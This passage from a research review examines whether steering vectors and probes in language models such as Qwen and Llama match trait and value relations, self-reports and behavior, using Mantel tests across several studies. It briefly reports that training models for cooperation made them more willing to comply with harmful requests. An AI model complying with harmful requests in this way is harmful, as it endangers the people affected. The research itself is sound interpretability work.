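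Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then steered the models without a role prompt and counted answers that were fully in role and coherent. In Qwen, the share rose from 9.3% to 32.0%, about the same as with a role prompt. In Llama, the best gain was 7 percentage points, and only when the model always chose its most likely next word. Steering raised the average rating for staying in role above the unsteered level in 37 of the 70 combinations of layer and strength they tried in Qwen, but in none of the 103 they tried in Llama.

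Llama can play these roles, since a role prompt beat steering by about 20 percentage points. Steering has also worked in Llama, in the studies of altruism and personality. But a vector for French, built and applied in the same way as the role vectors, failed too. The problem may therefore be how Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built or applied their vectors. They suggest contrasting each role with an opposite instead of with the default assistant, and adding the vector to the prompt as well as the answer. The second change seems less promising, because Blas and colleagues steered the same model by adding vectors only to its answers.

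Llama's role vectors have reliability and discriminant evidence for their construct validity, but changing them hardly changes the model's behavior. Similarly, the preference vector in Qwen-3.5-122B predicts utilities well but barely steers choices. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study by Frising and Balcells in which Big Five directions worked well as probes but less well for steering.

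### Transfer to new tasks

A vector that steers well in one setting may not do so in another. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used the persona vector method to make 36 vectors for writing preferences a user might have, such as a formal tone, emojis or rhyme. The study therefore tests how well steering generalizes, not what the models themselves prefer.

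The best layer and strength for each vector were chosen on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. The vectors were then applied to 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many preferences came through less clearly in these new tasks, especially in the summaries. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred poorly in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while tweet-like style became more pronounced.

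Different language models graded the two settings on different scales, so part of the change could come from the grading. But Subbiah and colleagues also found large differences between preferences on the original questions. Formal tone and step-by-step structure worked well in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format worked poorly. Vectors seem to work best for qualities that affect a whole text and that chatbots often show anyway. Combining two vectors weakened their effects further, lowering the average expression of each preference by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the method and model.

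A vector's effect on one task doesn't establish its effect on a preference factor across contexts. A researcher who steers a model in the Dictator Game, for example, would still need to measure the effect on other ways of helping people before calling the result a change in altruism.

### How far the result on risk-taking generalizes

Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one trait. They chose risk-taking partly because earlier work had repeatedly failed to connect models' self-reports about it to their behavior, so it may be an unusually difficult case. The two studies of altruism support this possibility, because their vectors did change choices. But neither study gave the steered model a personality questionnaire, so neither shows that the same direction changes both self-reports and choices.

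Another limitation is that all four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models' self-descriptions might match their behavior more closely. Outside researchers can't steer the leading commercial models because they don't have access to the activations, but they could repeat the experiment on larger open models, such as the 122-billion-parameter Qwen that Gilg and colleagues studied. The games also involve single decisions, while an agent working on a long task makes many decisions that depend on one another.

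Steering these models along directions built from their choices barely changed their self-reports, but training could create a link between the two. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Researchers could test whether such training links choices and self-reports inside the network by building new directions from the trained model's choices and checking whether steering along them now changes its questionnaire answers.

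## Do the relations among many factors match the relations among their directions?

In some larger language models, directions for personality traits and values relate to one another much as those traits and values do in people. This is limited evidence about preference factors, because the main studies compare the directions with human data or theory, not with correlations among the model's own scores.

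### Comparing two tables

When researchers have many traits, they can compare relations instead of testing one direction at a time. Suppose a researcher measures three traits in many personas and finds a direction for each trait:

| Pair of traits | Correlation between scores | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing and cheerful | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Outgoing and anxious | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Cheerful and anxious | −0.4 | −0.3 |

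The two columns correlate at 0.94. Each cosine compares two directions from the same model, so this method can also compare two models, or a model and a group of people, that share no coordinates.

An ordinary significance test would treat the pairs as independent, but each trait appears in two of them, so one badly measured trait would distort both. The Mantel test, which the biostatistician Nathan Mantel published in 1967, avoids this problem by shuffling the trait names in one table and recomputing the correlation. For example, swapping "outgoing" and "anxious" among the directions changes the cosines to −0.3, 0.0 and 0.4, and the correlation falls to −0.88. The p-value is the share of all orderings of the names that match at least as well as the true one. Three traits have only six orderings, so the p-value is 1/6, or 17%, even though the true ordering matches best. With 16 traits there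 are about 21 trillion orderings, so researchers try a random sample of them.

A high Mantel r, the correlation between the two tables, doesn't show that each direction represents its trait. Reversing all three directions would leave every cosine between them the same, but steering toward "outgoing" would then make the model withdrawn. Cosines are also an imperfect substitute for correlations between readings, as they were for the probes from different personas.

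Synonyms can produce a match too, since a model needs little knowledge of personality to treat "warm" and "friendly" alike. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) checked for this with 385 traits in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They built the human table from volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters, and got the directions by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct act out the two ends of each trait. The Mantel r was 0.77, and 0.71 after they left out pairs within groups of near-synonyms.

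Their prompts also named characters whom the volunteers had rated as extreme on the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", so two traits with the same typical characters would tend to get similar directions. On 220 traits, removing the names lowered the Mantel r from 0.775 to 0.635, so the characters explain only part of the match.

### Students' answers and models' directions

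*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) also measured how models behave. Its human data came from 272 Taiwanese university students who filled in seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese, on subjects including empathy, mood, personality and loneliness. The 114 questions form 16 subscales, which make 120 pairs of subscales. The 14 models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each size came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, also trained to follow instructions.

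To find a direction for loneliness, Hsu and colleagues wrote prompts that described a person through answers to all 114 questions. The loneliness questions had the highest possible answers in one version and the lowest in the other, and all other answers were random. The model then answered open-ended questions, such as how it spends a weekend, and they took the difference between the average activations for the two versions. Because the other answers were random, the prompts did not show that lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life, so that connection had to come from the model.

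The cosines between the directions matched the students' correlations best in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a Mantel r of 0.66. The r was 0.42 in the 7B instruct version and 0.37 in Llama 8B Instruct. It was near zero in smaller instruct models and no higher than 0.14 in any base model. Similar wording in the questions explained almost none of the match. Hsu and colleagues picked the layer where the match was best, which somewhat inflates the 0.66. At a fixed 60% of the network's depth, the r was 0.51.

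To measure behavior, they gave the model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the others as that student would. They then correlated the model's answers with the students' real scores, for example to see whether it gave lower life satisfaction scores to students who had reported more loneliness. They plotted these correlations against those in the students' own answers. A slope of 1 means the model links traits as strongly as the students' answers do, and a higher slope means it exaggerates the links.

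| Model | Mantel r of directions | Slope in behavior | Slope from probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.38 |
| Llama 8B Base | −0.06 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 0.13 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.77 |

Across all 14 models, the Mantel r of the directions correlated with the slope in behavior at 0.68, and at 0.69 after controlling for model size. The correlation was 0.90 among instruct models and 0.17 among base models. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064), because each group contained just seven closely related models.

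The 0.68 relates how humanlike a model's directions are to how strongly the model links traits, so it doesn't show that the directions match the model's own behavior. Suppose a model treated outgoing people as anxious, and its directions linked those traits in the same way. The directions would match the model's behavior but get a low Mantel r, because the students' answers don't follow that pattern.

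It is also unclear whether the larger models exaggerate the human correlations. Noise in the students' answers weakens those correlations (attenuation), which makes a model's correlations look too strong. After correcting for this, Hsu and colleagues found slopes between 1.19 and 1.39 for models with at least 7 billion parameters when they compared whole questionnaires, but between 0.62 and 0.92 when they used all 16 subscales. They trust the first result more, because some subscales have only two questions and their reliability is hard to estimate.

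The results for the base models are the most puzzling. The correlations in Qwen 14B Base's answers match the students' almost as well as two random halves of the student sample match each other, but the relations among its directions barely match the students' correlations. Either a model can link traits in a humanlike way without its directions being related in that way, or this method of finding directions doesn't work well on base models.

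### Slopes from probes

Hsu and colleagues also trained probes on nine of the models. Each probe used the activations just before the model answered a question to predict the student's real answer, which wasn't in the prompt. Correlations among these predictions gave slopes between 1.38 and 1.77, while the slopes from the models' own answers ranged from 0.52 to 1.53. Even small models may link traits strongly in their activations and lose some of that strength by the time they answer.

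However, the probes themselves inflate the correlations. Hsu and colleagues simulated 272 people whose scores had the same correlations as the students', encoded those scores in random artificial activations, added noise and trained the same kind of probe. The slope should have been 1, but it was about 1.05 with little noise and about 1.5 with a lot. This is probably because a probe that can't detect loneliness accurately relies on traits that correlate with it, such as low life satisfaction, so its predictions for the two correlate too strongly.

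They estimated this inflation for each model and subtracted it. The adjusted slopes ranged from −0.09 in Qwen 3B Instruct to 0.66 in Qwen 14B Instruct, so the 3B model's high slope may come entirely from the probe. The adjusted slopes still correlated at 0.88 with the slopes in behavior. The adjustment is rough because they estimated the noise from the reliability of the trait directions, not from the probes.

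The links between questionnaires in the probes' predictions also correlated with the links in the model's own answers, at 0.94 in Llama 8B Instruct and 0.84 in Qwen 14B Base. These correlations don't establish the match between internal and behavioral relations that the directions failed to show. The probes learned from the students' answers, which the model's answers resemble, so the two sets of links would be similar even if the model made no use of what the probes read.

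### Steering sixteen subscales

Steering can test the relations more directly. If a model links traits as people do, steering it toward loneliness should also lower the life satisfaction it reports. Hsu and colleagues steered Llama 8B Instruct along a direction for each of the 16 subscales and measured the change in its answers on all 16. They removed overall differences between the rows and columns of the resulting table, since some directions change every answer and some answers are easy to change. The remaining pattern resembled the correlations in the students' data (Mantel r = 0.28, p = 0.009).

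These directions were the weights of probes trained on the students' scores, so they may already have reflected some of the correlations among those scores. The directions from high and low profiles, which had produced the humanlike cosines, gave only 0.14 (p = 0.216). That test included only the nine subscales with reasonably reliable directions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Another run on the same model also gave a weaker result than 0.28. Hsu and colleagues call all of these experiments exploratory.

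### Twenty values on a circle

A theory can replace the human data. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. The expected similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites.

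They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and one that didn't, and compared seven ways of making a steering vector. Four of the methods start from the contrast between activations for the two answers. The other three adjust a vector to make the model favor the answer that expresses the value. Before computing cosines, they subtracted the average of the 20 vectors, which removes anything all the values share.

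| Measure | Method | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the circle | Activation contrast | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| | Optimized for output | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Gain on the steered value, in percentage points | Activation contrast | 9.4 to 11.7 | 6.6 to 19.9 |
| | Optimized for output | 5.5 to 9.6 | 6.0 to 7.5 |

In Qwen, the optimized vectors steered the target value nearly as well as most of the others but showed almost no sign of the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that optimization can produce any vector that changes the answer, whether or not the model uses it to represent the value. In Llama, vectors from three of the four contrast methods also steered much better than the optimized vectors, so the two kinds steer similarly well mainly in Qwen.

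The reported p-value for the best match is below 10⁻¹³, but the calculation treats the 190 pairs of values as independent. A Mantel test would have been more suitable. Any such comparison would also not detect an error in which each vector was labeled with the next value around the circle, because the circle's symmetry would make the match exactly as good.

Some of the match may come from the questions, since most were based on arguments that annotators could label with several values, and related values may often share an argument. In a sample where about half of the arguments had a single label, the correlation for the simple difference of means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. The match for unsteered activations also fell, so the change in the sample could explain part of the drop. The contrast methods still did clearly better than the optimized ones.

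### Does steering one value move related values?

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered toward each value and measured how often the model chose answers that expressed the other 19. They corrected for values that were easy to change and vectors that changed everything, then grouped the pairs of values by distance around the circle. In theory, steering toward a value should increase choices for its neighbors most and for opposing values least. On a scale where 1 means that the effect fell steadily with distance, the contrast methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama. The optimized vectors scored at most 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama.

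Across the 14 combinations of method and model, vectors that matched the circle better also moved other values more closely in line with the theory (rank correlation 0.84). But success on the target value predicted this almost as well (0.78), so the first correlation may simply reflect that better vectors have clearer effects.

Part of this agreement may be automatic. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.7, steering by 1 along the first raises the reading along the second by 0.7, whatever the directions mean. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, derive a correction for this. To raise only the first reading, they would add 1.96 times the first direction and subtract 1.37 times the second:

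first reading: 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1

second reading: 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0

The correction was tested on four values in debates about climate change. Without it, judges found that steered answers emphasized the target value more than unsteered ones in 55.2% of comparisons, and the other values more in 49.4%. With it, these figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. The correction therefore worked mostly by reducing emphasis on the other values.

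In the uncorrected result, however, the other values stayed at 49.4%. A cosine of 0.7 would suggest that about 70% of the effect carries over to them, which would put them near 54%. Overlapping directions therefore don't always have overlapping effects on behavior.

Cosines also depend on how researchers find the directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Pan and colleagues found cosines between 0.70 and 0.85 for contrast directions, but below 0.20 for probes trained to detect the same four values. The contrast directions came from comparing a prompt that emphasized a value with a neutral prompt, so all four may include a general tendency to express opinions. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions from the same table of scores, depending on which set of directions she compared it with.

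### Why instruction tuning seems to have opposite effects

After instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an instruct model, the match was better in one study and worse in the other. The Mantel r that Hsu and colleagues measured rose from 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B to 0.66 in its instruct version. In the study of Qwen3.5-9B by Abootorabi and colleagues, the match to the circle fell from 0.46 to 0.24 for the difference-of-means vectors and from 0.51 to 0.33 for their best method.

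The most likely explanation is that the two studies gave the models different tasks. Hsu and colleagues had each model write in character, based on a list of 114 questionnaire answers. A base model hasn't been trained to follow such a prompt. If it writes much the same text for a lonely person as for a sociable one, the difference in activations is mostly noise, and the cosines can't match the relations among the factors. Abootorabi and colleagues used answers that were already written, so the model only had to process them, which a base model can do well.

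The probes in the first study support this explanation. Their predictions of the students' answers reproduced the students' correlations about as well from base models' activations as from instruct models' activations, so the base models did hold information about the traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also supports it, finding that persona vectors from early in a base model's training could still steer the finished chatbot. This suggests that instruction tuning doesn't create these directions from scratch. The paper also attributes an apparent increase in the "evil" trait after one stage of training to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models.

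This could explain why the match improves in the first study, but not why it gets worse in the second. Instruction tuning may actually weaken the circle of values. Chatbots learn to favor some values, such as honesty and care for others, which could rearrange the directions in ways that Schwartz's theory doesn't predict. Even the raw activations in Qwen3.5-9B matched the circle less well after instruction tuning (0.13, down from 0.22).

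The conflicting results also come from few models. Abootorabi and colleagues compared one base model with its instruct version. Hsu and colleagues compared seven such pairs, but only the three largest showed much improvement. The studies also used different references. One compared traits such as loneliness and extraversion with human data, and the other compared values with theory. Instruction tuning might bring traits closer to human data while moving values away from theory. Researchers could separate these explanations by using both ways of finding directions on the same pair of models, for both traits and values.

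### Human relations and the model's own

Neither study would settle whether directions match preference factors, even if the two agreed on instruction tuning. A language model learns from text about people, so its directions may reflect how people describe traits while its own choices follow a different pattern. The directions could also match the model's own scores well even if they match data from people poorly.

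Traits go together differently in models than in people. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models to show one of 24 traits at a time and measured how the others changed. Human correlations between the traits, as recalled by Claude Opus 5.5, predicted these changes at only 0.32, compared with 0.71 for results from other language models. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology.

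These effects were often one-sided. When Hunter and colleagues trained the models on examples, the effect of one trait on a second predicted the reverse effect at only 0.18. The figure was 0.56 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for showing a trait. The cosine between two directions is the same in both orders, so cosines can't fully match a table of one-sided effects. Correlations between scores are also the same in both orders, so it would be fairer to compare cosines with those.

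Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, asked Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT questions about 17 values under 101 role settings, while amplifying one of 25 features from a sparse autoencoder. They then used a causal discovery algorithm to build graphs from the answers, showing which values seemed to influence which others. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote a graph based on Schwartz's theory.

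Kang and colleagues tested the graphs on new roles and questions. Whenever a value changed, they checked how often the values that should follow from it also changed, and how often the other values changed.

| Model and intervention | Model's graph: predicted values | Model's graph: other values | Theory's graph: predicted values | Theory's graph: other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
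| Gemma, steering | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, steering | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

In every case, the values that the theory-based graph predicted would change did so less often than the others. The graphs built from the models' answers did better, most clearly for steering in Llama. The steering tests used features from the same set used to build these graphs, which may have given them an advantage, but the role prompts were new. Graphs that the models wrote about themselves did no better than the one by GPT-4o, so asking a model how its values relate is a poor substitute for measuring those relations.

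This doesn't contradict the circle that Abootorabi and colleagues found. With a rank correlation of 0.51, many relations could still differ from the theory. The two studies also used different models, and Kang and colleagues counted only whether a value changed, not whether it rose or fell. Their graph from GPT-4o is one reading of Schwartz's theory, not a measurement of human values.

To test whether directions match a model's own factors, researchers would need to correlate the model's factor scores across many personas, using choices instead of questionnaires, and find the directions from separate data. The most informative pairs of factors would be those that correlate differently in the model than in people. For example, if a model's more cooperative personas were also more willing to comply with harmful requests, while more cooperative people were less willing, a positive cosine between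 the directions for these two traits would match the model's own pattern, and a negative one would match the human pattern.
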